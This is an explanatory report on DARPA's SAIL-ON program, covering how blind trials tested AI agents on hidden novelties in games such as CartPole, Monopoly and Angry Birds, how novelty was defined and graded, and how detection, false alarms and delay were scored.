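# What DARPA's SAIL-ON evaluations found about AI agents facing novelty

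## The SAIL-ON program and its blind trials

The Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty program, or SAIL-ON, was run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from 2019 to 2023. It studied how AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own, perform when a task changes in a way their designers did not foresee. DARPA paid some teams to build agents that could notice such changes and adapt to them. It paid other teams to build games and recognition tasks, change them in secret, and score the agents. In the program, "novelty" meant a sudden, lasting change to a task that violates an assumption built into the agent.

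In *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), DARPA's announcement of the program, program manager Ted Senator explained the idea with chess. He asked how an AI system would cope if the board grew in the middle of a game, rooks began to move like bishops, or the aim became to capture all the opponent's pawns. A program trained on ordinary chess would keep playing ordinary chess. Senator split the ability such a program lacks into four steps: recognise that the world has changed, characterise how it changed, adapt the response, and update the model of the world.

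### Why DARPA began it

DARPA wanted this ability for military systems. Senator pointed out that self-driving cars had learned from tens of millions of miles of driving on roads with known rules, and that collecting that much data for vehicles that travel off-road through hostile territory would be impractical. A month later, DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), listed approaches that had fallen short. Expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules, were brittle and expensive to update as the world changed. AlphaGo Zero (which plays Go) and Libratus (which plays poker) had generated huge numbers of practice games for themselves, but the rules never changed from one game to the next. Autonomous vehicles did meet surprises, but their makers dealt with them by retraining the software afterwards.

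DARPA also criticized how novelty was tested. When researchers had studied novelty at all, they had usually invented the surprises themselves and then shown that their own system could handle them. This is a weak test even when everybody is honest, because a designer who knows that the pole is about to get heavier has already thought about heavy poles, and some of that thinking ends up in the agent. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) says that such experiments misrepresent what the agent can do in an open world and often lead to systems that fail once deployed.

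Open-set recognition, an existing line of research, came fairly close to what DARPA wanted. An ordinary image classifier has to put every picture into one of the classes it learned, so it gives a photograph of an unfamiliar animal the name of a familiar one. Open-set recognition adds one more possible answer, "none of the known classes". As *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) explains, a sample with a lot of new information can't be reliably assigned to a known class, so it belongs in an unknown one. DARPA accepted that these classifiers worked with reasonable accuracy, but only on well-defined problems, such as noticing letters among images of digits, or animal species missing from the training set. They didn't help when the rules, the goal or the environment changed, as in Senator's chess example, where the rooks move like bishops but every piece looks familiar.

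### Teams, phases and the firewall

DARPA divided the work among three groups. Agent teams built the agents, and evaluation teams built the test environments, created the novelties and scored the agents. A government team was to check the agents independently and, late in the program, try them in a military simulation. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) mapped out possible military novelties for that simulation. The program was planned to last 42 months, with 18 months to set up the infrastructure and first capabilities, followed by two 12-month phases with harder challenges. According to Holder and colleagues, DARPA selected ten agent teams and six evaluation teams and held three major evaluations.

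Two rules were meant to solve the problem of teams testing agents on novelties they had invented themselves. A firewall separated the people who made the novelties from the people who made the agents. Every agent also had to be tested in several environments, so that a team could not simply tune it to guesses about how one game might change. By the end of the program, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three environments, plus the military one.

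DARPA deliberately let some information through the firewall. It required the evaluation teams to supply software, documentation and technical support, because designers had to connect their agents to a game before the agents could play it. Agent teams therefore knew the normal version of each environment well. They also got some sample novelties to practise on, which *OpenMIND*, a presentation by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues from one of the agent teams, calls "a very small set". The evaluation teams used other novelties for scoring and kept them secret from the agents' designers during the evaluation, and often afterwards. Musliner and colleagues describe this arrangement as single-blind, because the evaluators knew the novelties and the designers did not.

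### One trial, from first instance to last

Every test consisted of trials. A trial is a sequence of instances, each of which is one unit of the task, such as a game of Monopoly, a level of Angry Birds or a batch of images. The sequence starts normally and has one novelty introduced at a hidden point. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in general form, and the accounts from other environments follow the same outline.

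Before a trial, the agent trains only on normal instances. The trial also starts with normal instances, but the agent does not know how many there will be. It gets one attempt at each instance, in a fixed order. After each attempt, the evaluators record the agent's performance and its estimate of the probability that the world has changed. The agent also supplies a threshold, and an estimate above it counts as a report of novelty. In Monopoly, the agent sends a yes-or-no signal instead. A report made while the instances are still normal is a false alarm.

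At some point the environment switches without announcement, and every instance from then on contains the novelty. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives the example of a 40-game Monopoly trial in which games 1 to 9 follow the usual rules and games 10 to 40 follow the changed ones. The evaluators vary the switch point within a narrow range from trial to trial, so an agent cannot find it by counting games. The novelty itself can also vary from game to game. If the change is to the number of dice, the software may draw a new number from a fixed range of three to five at the start of every game. Trial lengths differed in other environments. Pinto and colleagues, for example, ran 10 to 20 normal Angry Birds levels followed by 100 changed ones.

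After the switch, the agent must keep playing. It may not go offline to retrain, and it can learn about the novelty only from the remaining instances.

A baseline agent, which is competent at the task but has no means of handling novelty, also goes through the same kind of trial. Without it, the scores would be very hard to interpret. If an agent wins fewer games after the switch, it may have failed to adapt, or the new rules may make winning harder for any agent. Some novelties make the task easier, so an agent that hasn't detected the change may appear to improve. Comparing the agent with the baseline on the changed task can distinguish these cases.

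After each trial, the agent returns to its pre-trial state, losing everything it learned, before it faces the same novelty or another one. Without this reset, an agent could remember the previous trial and would no longer be meeting the novelty for the first time. Pinto and colleagues ran 900 trials, 50 for each of 18 novelties. In the software that Washington State University (WSU) published for two of its environments, the agent's own code handles the reset. WSU instructs agent teams to save the trained model and restore it before each trial. The software can also run trials in which the agent is told that novelty has arrived, sometimes with hints, so that evaluators can study adaptation separately from detection.

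The designers knew the format, and Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know a change happens only once in a trial. But the designers did not know what would change, or when. The change was still a real surprise, though a milder one than a deployed system would face, since nobody warns a deployed system that a change may be coming.

### The environments

WSU built and ran a three-dimensional version of CartPole, a classic control problem. The agent tries to keep a pole balanced on a cart for 200 time steps by pushing the cart forward, back, left or right, or leaving it alone, while other objects move around the same space. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's input as 37 to 73 numbers, rather than an image. They give the positions and velocities of the cart, the pole and the moving objects,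 and the positions of the walls.

WSU was also responsible for VizDoom, a research environment based on the shooting game Doom. The agent moves among obstacles, turns and shoots at enemies. Here too it works from a list of numbers describing the scene, although the software can also provide images.

For Monopoly, the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California (USC) wrote a simulator called GNOME and ran the evaluations. The tested agent takes one of the four seats, and three players with hand-written strategies take the others. The agent follows the game through the simulator's records of play, not by looking at a board. Its basic score is the fraction of games it wins. Kejriwal and Thomas mention a library of about 45 to 50 novelties for these evaluations.

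The Australian National University (ANU) ran the Angry Birds tests on a research clone of the game. The agent sees a level in which blocks of wood, ice and stone shelter pigs, and it launches birds at them to score points. Gravity, friction and mass affect each shot, so the agent needs some knowledge of physics, either learned or built in.

Polycraft, from the University of Texas at Dallas, is a crafting world based on Minecraft. The agent perceives the blocks and items around it, collects materials such as logs from trees, and follows recipes to turn them into other items. Each action has a cost, so the total cost of reaching a goal depends on which actions the agent takes.

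In the recognition tasks, an agent had to name the object in an image or the activity in a recording of people. Unlike a game-playing agent, it could not act to find out more, but it could ask for the correct labels of some examples. Because people have to supply these labels, an evaluator may limit how many the agent gets. Holder and colleagues do not name the team that ran these tests.

DARPA originally planned one environment for each evaluation team, but WSU ended up with more. Its instructions list CartPole, VizDoom and a third environment, smartenv, which the public release leaves out. The agents also varied, and two of the first three agent teams that USC evaluated used planning or probabilistic reasoning instead of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind most famous game-playing programs.

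### What "independent" meant

Independence in SAIL-ON meant that the people who built an agent did not write, choose or see in advance the novelties used to score it. This directly addressed the flaw DARPA had complained about, and made the evaluations much more independent than those in most AI research of the time.

The evaluators were still connected to the program. DARPA paid them, as Kejriwal and Thomas and Pinto and colleagues acknowledge in their papers. One agent team, in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), credits its Monopoly scores to "an independent evaluator separately funded by DARPA", which is accurate if "separately" means under a separate contract from the same agency. Evaluators and agent teams could also work closely together. WSU's evaluators and the agent's designers, who were mostly at the University of Colorado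 Colorado Springs, jointly modified the physics software under CartPole and then wrote up the results together in the paper by Boult and colleagues. The designers still did not know the novelties, but this was collaboration under a secrecy rule rather than an outside audit.

The protection also relied partly on trust. An agent might detect a novelty from a technical side effect, such as an unfamiliar entry in the data it receives, without understanding anything about the game. Kejriwal and Thomas write that the Monopoly evaluations needed "an element of good faith" from agent teams not to exploit such cues. USC also released small batches of used novelties between evaluations to help teams improve, then scored the agents on novelties it had kept back. Designers could therefore learn what USC's novelties tended to look like, which may have helped their agents in later evaluations.

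Secrecy made the tests worth running, but Holder and colleagues concede that it also makes the results hard for peer reviewers to verify. Their own overview draws lessons from the three evaluations without giving the scores, and its authors include an evaluator, the developer of one of the agents and Senator himself. Many of the public scores come from papers by the agent teams, who chose which results to publish.

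How much a score shows depends on who ran the test, so this report sorts the evidence under two labels. In a *hidden-novelty test by an evaluation team*, the evaluators chose the novelties, kept them from the agent's designers and ran the trials. The Monopoly scores in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* belong here because evaluators ran the trials, even though an agent team published the results. In a *test by the designers*, the agent's own team ran the trials, on novelties it had invented or already seen. Such a test can show that a mechanism works or that one version of an agent beats another, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent can handle a change nobody on its team had thought of.

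## What counted as a novelty

The evaluation teams could keep their novelties secret, but they first had to agree on what counted as a novelty. In its call for proposals, DARPA defined novel situations as those that violate implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the outside world, including other agents, the environment and their interactions. Kejriwal and Thomas quote this definition and think it is good, but note that it is broad.

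### Whose assumption?

An explicit assumption is one that somebody wrote down, such as a line of code that rolls two dice, while an implicit one is not written anywhere. A neural network that practised CartPole under constant gravity may contain no number for gravity, yet it has learned to push the cart in ways that suit that gravity. Both kinds of assumption belong to the agent, so whether a change is novel depends on which agent meets it. If Monopoly switches from two dice to three, an agent that calculates its chances from a fixed table for two dice now has the wrong table. But the switch violates nothing in the model of an agent that reads the number of dice from the game and recalculates, because that agent never assumed there would be two.

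Chadwick and colleagues give a military example. If an agent's model puts the maximum range of enemy missiles at 50 km and a missile then flies 51 km, that is technically a novelty. But it probably won't affect the agent, and real missiles vary by about that much anyway, so the researchers chose not to focus on such cases.

Evaluators couldn't apply this definition directly, because they had no practical way to list every assumption in ten teams' agents. Instead, they changed the environment and presumed that an agent trained only on the normal version would expect the normal version. This is usually correct. When it is wrong, the agent loses detection marks for not reporting a change that didn't contradict its expectations.

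### Attempts at a stricter definition

Pat Langley, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote about the same problem as the program began. His *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019) describes agents that respond to "sudden, long-term changes in their environments", such as an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that strays near a volcanic vent, where it meets unfamiliar upward currents and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries. Langley adds to DARPA's wording that the change must be reasonably stable, since otherwise learning about it has little point, and that it must make the agent perform worse. Holder and colleagues kept the second condition in their 2025 account of the field. DARPA's definition doesn't require any harm to performance, and some of the evaluation teams' novelties caused none.

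A group drawn from several SAIL-ON teams produced a mathematical version. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate the world, the part of it that the agent observes, and the agent's internal state. Let E be the set of world states the agent has encountered so far, and let D(w, w′) measure how much two states differ for the purposes of the task. A new state w′ is then a *world novelty* if

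min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w in E.

A state counts as novel if it differs from even the most similar past state by more than a threshold δ. An *observation novelty* meets the same test, applied to what reaches the agent's sensors. An *agent novelty* occurs when the agent can't match its input to any state it knows, or flags the input as new.

The world, the observations and the agent's reaction don't always change together. If someone adds an invisible second cart to CartPole that never touches the first, the world has changed but the observations haven't. Boult and colleagues call this an *imperceptible* novelty. In a *faux* novelty, the world is the same but the observation or the agent's reaction is new. An *ignored* novelty is one that the agent fails to register.

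Unlike DARPA's test, which depends on the agent's assumptions, this one depends on what the agent has experienced. If a designer writes code for three dice but the agent has only seen two, a third die is a world novelty that violates no assumption. What counts as novel also depends on which D and δ someone chooses. Boult and colleagues accept this and say that every task has infinitely many possible theories of novelty.

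Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, define novelty as the difference between two environments, whatever any agent has seen. They object to defining it through the agent because two agents with different histories would then never face the same novelty and couldn't be properly compared. In their formal language, an environment consists of rules plus a generator of starting situations, and a novelty is a list of edits to either. They define 30 kinds of edit to the rules alone. One edit, for example, makes every push in CartPole use up part of a limited supply of force. They acknowledge as a failing that the language can't express a change in what the agent can observe, such as a robot losing its GPS signal.

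Boult and colleagues had already argued against relying on such lists, because any list of edits describes a closed world and so must omit some of what an open world can produce. This objection seems right for deployed systems, but an evaluator who has to run the same trial on several agents needs an exact specification of the change, and only the environment-based definition provides one. In effect, SAIL-ON used the environment-based definition to determine when a trial contained novelty and the agent-based definition to explain why novelty mattered.

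### Outliers, drift and unseen classes

An outlier is an unusual event in a world that hasn't changed. Three rolls of two fair dice will all come up double six once in 46,656 attempts on average, and an agent would be wrong to revise its model of the dice when this happens. A novelty lasts for the rest of the trial, so the agent can wait for more evidence, but it will then report the novelty later.

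Drift is slow enough that a system can keep up with it by retraining as the data shift. For this reason, Holder and colleagues distinguish open-world AI from continual learning, where the change is typically more gradual and stays within what the agent can already do. Research on drift and anomalies mostly deals with shifting statistical distributions, whereas Kejriwal and Thomas were more interested in structural changes, such as a new rule that the agent must work out from a handful of observations.

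An unseen class, which open-set recognition was built to detect, is one of many kinds of novelty. Molineaux and colleagues don't count a new object of an existing type as object novelty, and they count a new type only if it affects how the environment works or how the evaluator scores performance.

### From three categories to eight types

According to Langley, Senator listed nine kinds of novelty at DARPA's first presentation to prospective teams: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. The first phase covered the first three, which Kejriwal and Thomas illustrate with games. A new kind of building in Monopoly, besides houses and hotels, is a *class* novelty. A change to a property's colour, price or rent is an *attribute* novelty. A *representation* novelty changes how a game is presented, for example by turning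 the Angry Birds screen upside down.

A working group from the program later rearranged the list into eight types. Class, attribute and representation became three ways any of the eight could change, so there could be, for example, a new class of object or a new attribute of an agent. The schedule in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) put objects in the first phase; agents, actions, relations and interactions in the second; and the remaining three types in the last. The sixth type was still called "rules" at that point and later became "environment".

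The chess examples below come from Holder and colleagues. The CartPole examples come from Molineaux and colleagues, whose version has several carts, loose blocks and other agents.

| Type | What changes | Chess | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals | The board gains columns | Blocks start out moving twice as fast |
| Agents | Others that pursue goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | Other agents push with a different force |
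| Actions | What other agents do | The opponent takes longer over each move | Agents can transfer a cart's velocity to blocks |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | Carts must keep a minimum distance from blocks |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing a piece also removes the capturing player's piece | An agent can switch to a nearby cart |
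| Environment | Conditions independent of any one thing | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square | A jolt of gravity tilts the poles every 20 time units |
| Goals | What agents are trying to achieve | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win | The score rewards lasting without winning or losing |
| Events | Changes that no agent directly chooses | Captured pieces return after a delay | A moving gravitational anomaly pulls on carts in motion |

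The boundaries between categories are less clear than they look in the table. In Chadwick and colleagues' scheme, a broken sensor that sends a fighter jet no data is a relation novelty, but one that sends false data is an interaction novelty. Goals are especially confusing. The working group's definition mainly concerns the goals of *other* agents, and Chadwick and colleagues say that changing the tested agent's own goal would defeat the purpose of the experiment. Yet the chess example seems to change what both players must do to win, and Molineaux and colleagues' formal definition seems to allow this too, since it covers any change to how the environment calculates performance.

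Molineaux and colleagues report that different groups used different standards to create novelties. They also found that the type assigned to a change could depend on how the environment was described. Scores for "interaction novelties" in Monopoly and CartPole may therefore measure largely different things, despite the shared label.

### Easy, medium and hard

Evaluation teams usually made three versions of each novelty and graded them easy, medium and hard. Chadwick and colleagues work through the example of a missile's range, R, in kilometres. They draw it from a normal distribution with a different mean and standard deviation for each grade:

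- easy: R ~ N(50, 2)
- medium: R ~ N(55, 2.5)
- hard: R ~ N(60, 3)

These distributions overlap, so a range of 53 km could belong to the easy version or the medium one. Some teams avoided this by using uniform distributions with strict limits, or by fixing the values at 50, 55 and 60 km, as the military team did at first. If the agent's model already allowed ranges up to 50 km, as in the earlier example of the 51 km missile, half of the easy draws would also fit that model and so violate none of its expectations.

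It's also unclear what the grades were meant to measure. Doctor, Task and colleagues say the grades cover both detecting a novelty and adapting to it. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper with several of the same authors, mentions only adaptation. The difference matters because a novelty that is harder to adapt to can be easier to detect. A missile that outranges the old ones by 10 km is hard to fly around, but an agent that keeps losing aircraft at unexpected distances has plenty of evidence that something changed. A 1 km increase would require little adaptation but would also be harder to notice.

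### Changes that help, harm or make no difference

Some novelties change the best score that any agent could get, while others hurt only agents that fail to adapt. Boult and colleagues showed the difference in their own CartPole simulations, which involved no hidden novelties. Their agent chose each push by simulating its effect one step ahead, using fixed values for properties such as gravity and the length of the pole. They then put the agent in worlds where those values were wrong.

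The researchers were surprised that reasonable changes to gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of a push didn't affect how well the agent balanced the pole. A steady sideways force on the cart did, because it changed which way the agent should push. Once that force exceeded the agent's own push, the pole would fall whatever the agent did.

They measure the damage an agent could have avoided with *regret*:

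R = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*)

Here ℓ is the loss in world w, a is the agent's action and a* is the best action available. In CartPole the loss is 1 if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its permitted range, and 0 otherwise. A harmless change to gravity gives zero regret because the agent's loss is zero. An overwhelming sideways force also gives zero regret, because even the best action ends in failure. Adaptation can improve the score only for novelties between these extremes. Boult and colleagues call a novelty *managed* when regret stays close to zero.

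Some novelties make a task easier. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the jet's mission, though they preferred to study novelties that made it harder. An agent that keeps its old strategy after a helpful change may score as well as before, but lower than it could with a new strategy.

### A recoloured property, a loaded die and a bug

Kejriwal and Thomas describe two nearly identical changes to Monopoly, one that helps players and one that has no effect on play. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are the only blue ones. If the evaluators recolour only Boardwalk, making it lime green, each of the two becomes the sole property of its colour, and its owner can build on it immediately. If they recolour both lime green, the two still form a pair and only the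 name of the colour is different.

Whether the second version is a novelty depends on the definition. Under DARPA's wording, it is one for any agent whose model includes a list of the board's colours. Under Boult and colleagues' theory it need not be, because D measures differences that matter to the task, and this change makes none. It would apparently count under Molineaux and colleagues' test, since colour features in the rule about building, even though this change has no effect on that rule. Kejriwal and Thomas say it would hardly qualify as substantial, and that an ordinary agent could play on as long as its software can cope with an unfamiliar colour.

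They also mention a biased die, which they call a class novelty, though they admit it may not be a new class of object. A subtle bias is a harder case, such as a die that lands on six one time in five instead of one in six. The agent's assumption that the die is fair is false from the first roll, but a fair die could produce any of the individual rolls. The expected surplus of sixes takes about 500 rolls to reach two standard deviations, a common rough standard for ruling out luck. Boult and colleagues allow a change in probabilities to count as a world novelty, so this die may qualify, depending on δ. An agent that reports nothing for the first few hundred rolls is weighing the evidence sensibly, but it will be scored as slow to detect the novelty.

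Suppose the simulator has always had a bug that occasionally makes it charge the wrong rent, but the agent never encountered it in training. The bug then occurs during the normal part of a trial, and the agent reports a novelty. The report fits DARPA's wording because the agent's assumption about rent was wrong. On the environment-based view, nothing has changed, so the evaluators would record a false alarm even though the agent had good reason to report a novelty. If the bug garbled the message sent to the agent but didn't affect the game itself, Boult and colleagues would call it a faux novelty; their example is a transmission glitch that corrupts the picture of a familiar scene.

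### Predicting which novelties will be difficult

If evaluators could rate a novelty's difficulty beforehand, they could tell a capable agent from one that was given easy novelties. The simplest predictor of difficulty would be the novelty's type. Langley suggested that agents would recover more easily from changes to objects' categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities, and Senator's original list of types included a tentative ranking. But Chadwick and colleagues warn that a higher-numbered type isn't necessarily harder to detect or adapt to. Molineaux and colleagues say that every type contains novelties of varying difficulty, and they leave the question of which changes are hard for which agents to future research.

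Another approach was to measure the complexity of the environment. The two papers led by Doctor propose ways to do this, and the longer one groups its measures under dimensionality, sparsity and diversity. They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists whatever the agent does, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills. But Doctor and colleagues point out that complexity describes the space of possibilities, while difficulty concerns a specific novelty within it. An evaluator who knows that Monopoly is more complex than tic-tac-toe can't tell from that whether a third die is harder to handle than a recoloured Boardwalk.

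The Angry Birds evaluation team at ANU made more progress in predicting how hard individual novelties are to detect. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) considers objects that look normal but behave differently, such as stone blocks with altered friction. The method determines which objects a bird can reach, what each hit would set moving, and whether that movement would expose the change. For instance, altered friction shows when a block slides but not when it only falls.

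The method averages two scores between 0 and 1. The first is based on the share of reachable targets that would reveal nothing. If a player has four birds and one of five targets reveals the novelty, this score is 0.8 ÷ 4, or 0.2. If no target reveals it on the first shot and one in five does on the second, the score rises to (1 + 0.8) ÷ 4, or 0.45. The second score is based on the number of shots wasted by a player who always aims at the most informative target.

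No suitable AI agents were publicly available, so the team tested its predictions on 20 human volunteers who didn't know what the novelties were. For all three novelties tested, people noticed the change most often on levels rated easy and least often on levels rated hard. When the novelty was that pigs fell too slowly, everyone noticed on the easy levels and nobody did on the hard ones. This is good evidence that a level's layout affects detection. But the method assumes a player who knows the normal physics perfectly and never misses a visible difference. It also doesn't account for the size of the change, so doubling an object's mass gets the same rating as tripling it.

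Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, instead measured how hard novelties are to adapt to. They had 50 agents play at random, with and without each of 12 novelties, and collected the sequences of shots that won. They rated a novelty as more difficult if the winning shots were further from the original ones or fewer in number. They then ran agents designed to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels per novelty, but didn't say whether those agents' designers had seen the novelties.

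On average, the agents passed 39.5% of levels with novelties rated easy, 38.7% with those rated medium and 22.1% with those rated hard. The method distinguished the hard group but barely separated the other two. Individual predictions were less reliable. Two of the five medium novelties cut the pass rate by 17 and 19 points, while two of the three hard ones cut it by only 10 and 13. One easy novelty raised the pass rate by 20 points. Nikonova and colleagues count two of the 12 novelties as misclassified and suggest that more random play would improve the estimates.

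In 2025, after the program had ended, Holder and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear way" to measure a novelty's difficulty in advance, because nobody had found a set of variables that determined it and it depended heavily on the agent. In CartPole, for example, changing gravity within reason did not affect an agent that looked one step ahead, but it could easily disrupt one that had memorised how hard to push. The ANU methods avoid this problem by using a stand-in for the agent, either an ideal observer or a crowd of random players, so their ratings are reliable only as far as the real agent resembles the stand-in. They also require knowing what the novelty is. An evaluator knows this, but the designer of a deployed system would have to rate a change that nobody has thought of yet.

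## How detection, false alarms and recovery were scored

In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for one set of scores for noticing a change and another for acting well after it. It wanted both tracked against the number of changed examples the agent had met, such as hands of poker played since sevens became wild, so even these first metrics took speed into account. DARPA also planned to review them partway through each phase. Later versions appear in the 2022 paper by Pinto and colleagues, in the documentation of the program's evaluation software, and in the 2025 overview by Holder and colleagues. The detection scores are nearly the same in all three, but the recovery scores differ.

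### Scoring detection

On each instance, the agent either reports novelty or stays silent, which gives four counts for a trial:

- TP (true positives): changed instances on which the agent reports novelty
- FN (false negatives): changed instances on which it stays silent
- FP (false positives): normal instances on which it reports novelty
- TN (true negatives): normal instances on which it stays silent

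Pinto and colleagues use these counts to score a whole set of trials with the same novelty:

correctly detected trial rate = (trials with FP = 0 and TP > 0) ÷ (all trials)

false alarm rate = (trials with FP > 0) ÷ (all trials)

detection delay = average of n over the correctly detected trials

Here n is the number of changed instances that pass before the agent's first correct report. If a Monopoly trial switches to new rules at game 10 and the agent reports novelty after game 14, games 10 to 13 have passed, so n is 4. If the agent never reports novelty, the trial is a miss.

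A single false alarm disqualifies the trial, even if the agent then reports novelty throughout the changed part. Pinto and colleagues hold that an agent should not report a change before it happens. They treat a false alarm on the first level the same as one just before the switch, because the agent can't know how many normal levels remain.

Papers count the delay differently, so comparing their figures takes some care. Pinto and colleagues start at zero, as does DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, the software documentation page that defines the scores. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a later Angry Birds benchmark, includes the level on which the agent makes its report, so its delays are one level longer. A function in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics* also starts at one, but it returns a delay of one even for an agent that never reports, so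 anyone using its output has to remove the misses first.

### Why accuracy, precision and recall mislead

Researchers usually score detectors with these measures:

accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + FN)

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of the agent's reports that are right, and recall is the share of changed instances that it reports. These measures work well for a shuffled set of images, where each answer can be judged separately. But a trial has an order, so it matters whether the agent's first report comes after the switch, and how soon after.

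In a trial with 15 normal levels and 100 changed ones, an agent that reports novelty on every level is useless as a detector, yet its accuracy is 100 ÷ 115, or 87%, its precision is also 87%, and its recall is 100%. A more careful agent reports nothing during the normal levels and the first 20 changed ones, then reports novelty on the remaining 80. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 80% and its accuracy is only 83%. The useless agent also scores higher on F1, a common average of precision and recall, with 0.93 against 0.89. With 100 normal levels and 15 changed ones, the same behaviour would give the useless agent an accuracy of only 13%.

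Balanced accuracy is meant to correct for such uneven mixtures. It averages the agent's accuracy on changed levels and its accuracy on normal levels. But it gives 0.5 both to an agent that always reports novelty and to one that never does. Pinto and colleagues argue that a sensible detection score should be zero for both.

Precision also has a problem when an agent reports nothing for a whole trial, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Pinto and colleagues leave it undefined in that case, while the program's code sets it to zero. The code still calculates accuracy, precision, recall and F1, at nine thresholds between 0.175 and 0.9. Evaluators can therefore see how the results change when an agent must be more confident for its estimate to count as a report.

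### Two agents in Angry Birds

Pinto and colleagues tested their measures on two Angry Birds agents built to handle novelty. They ran 50 trials for each of 18 novelties, and each trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 changed ones. An evaluation team ran this test, but the paper calls the agents only A and B, and it numbers the novelties without describing them or saying what the agents' designers knew about them.

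The paper gives detection results for ten of the 36 possible pairings of agent and novelty. Pinto and colleagues picked these to show how the measures behave, so averaging them wouldn't give a fair overall score for either agent. The "missed" column below is what remains after subtracting correct detections and false alarms.

| Novelty | Agent | Accuracy | Recall | Correctly detected | False alarms | Missed | Delay (levels) |
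|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0% | 10% | 90% | – |
| 1 | B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 44.3 |
| 7 | B | 0.35 | 0.29 | 74% | 2% | 24% | 39.2 |
| 8 | B | 0.14 | 0.04 | 54% | 0% | 46% | 52.9 |
| 13 | B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 96% | 2% | 2% | 28.4 |
| 14 | B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4.3 |
| 15 | A | 0.93 | 0.93 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 8.8 |
| 15 | B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8.3 |
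| 16 | A | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0% | 12% | 88% | – |
| 18 | A | 0.35 | 0.29 | 44% | 4% | 52% | 31.6 |

Agent A never correctly detected novelty 1, while Agent B did in 60% of trials. B's best result was on novelty 14, which it detected in every trial, after an average of 4.3 changed levels.

The older measures hide some of these differences. On novelty 15, both agents have an accuracy of 0.93, although Agent A raised a false alarm in 16% of trials and Agent B in none. Agent A on novelty 18 and Agent B on novelty 7 have the same accuracy and recall, but A correctly detected the novelty in 44% of trials and B in 74%. Agent B's accuracy on novelty 8 is lower than Agent A's on novelty 1, although B detected the novelty in 54% of trials and A in none.

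That last comparison makes recall look like a slightly worse measure than it is. If B had kept reporting novelty 8 after first noticing it, its recall would have been about 0.25. It was 0.04, which means that in the trials where B noticed the change, it reported novelty on only about seven of the 100 changed levels. B apparently detected something and then went back to reporting no novelty. The correctly detected trial rate still counts these trials as detected, because one report is enough. Pinto and colleagues suggest a stricter version for inconsistent agents, which requires them to keep reporting novelty until the trial ends, but they used the lenient version here.

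The false alarm figures are more reliable when pooled. False alarms occur before the novelty is introduced, so they can't depend on which novelty is coming. Across the four novelties in the table, A raised false alarms in 21 of 200 trials, or about 10%. B did so in two of 300. A's 4% on novelty 18 and 16% on novelty 15 therefore look like chance variation around the same rate.

Correct detection rates are uncertain too, since each comes from only 50 trials. B's 60% on novelty 1 has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so it isn't clearly different from the 54% on novelty 8. But the gap between A's 0% and B's 60% is far too large to be due to chance.

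The average delay can be misleading because it leaves out trials in which the agent missed the change. A's average delay on novelty 18 was 31.6 levels, shorter than B's 39.2 on novelty 7, but A missed the change in 52% of trials. If each miss counts as a delay of 100 levels, the least it could have been, the averages become about 69 levels for A and 54 for B. Pinto and colleagues say that a high detection rate with a long delay is generally preferable to a low rate with a short one, because an agent with the higher rate has more potential to improve.

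### What an agent can score by guessing

An agent can also get a good detection rate by raising alarms at random. The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose an agent ignores the game and raises an alarm with probability 0.02 on each instance, in a trial with 15 normal instances and 100 changed ones.

chance of no alarm in the normal part = 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74

chance of at least one alarm in the changed part = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

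chance of a correct detection = 0.74 × 0.87 ≈ 0.64

The agent correctly detects novelty in about 64% of trials, gives a false alarm in about 26% and misses the novelty in the remaining 10%. When it is correct, its average delay is about 34 instances.

Agent B correctly detected novelty 1 in 60% of trials, with a delay of 44 levels. On those two measures alone, B did worse than a random agent that ignores the game. But a random agent with a false alarm rate as low as B's, two in 300 trials, would correctly detect the novelty in only about 4% of trials, so B was clearly responding to something in the changed levels.

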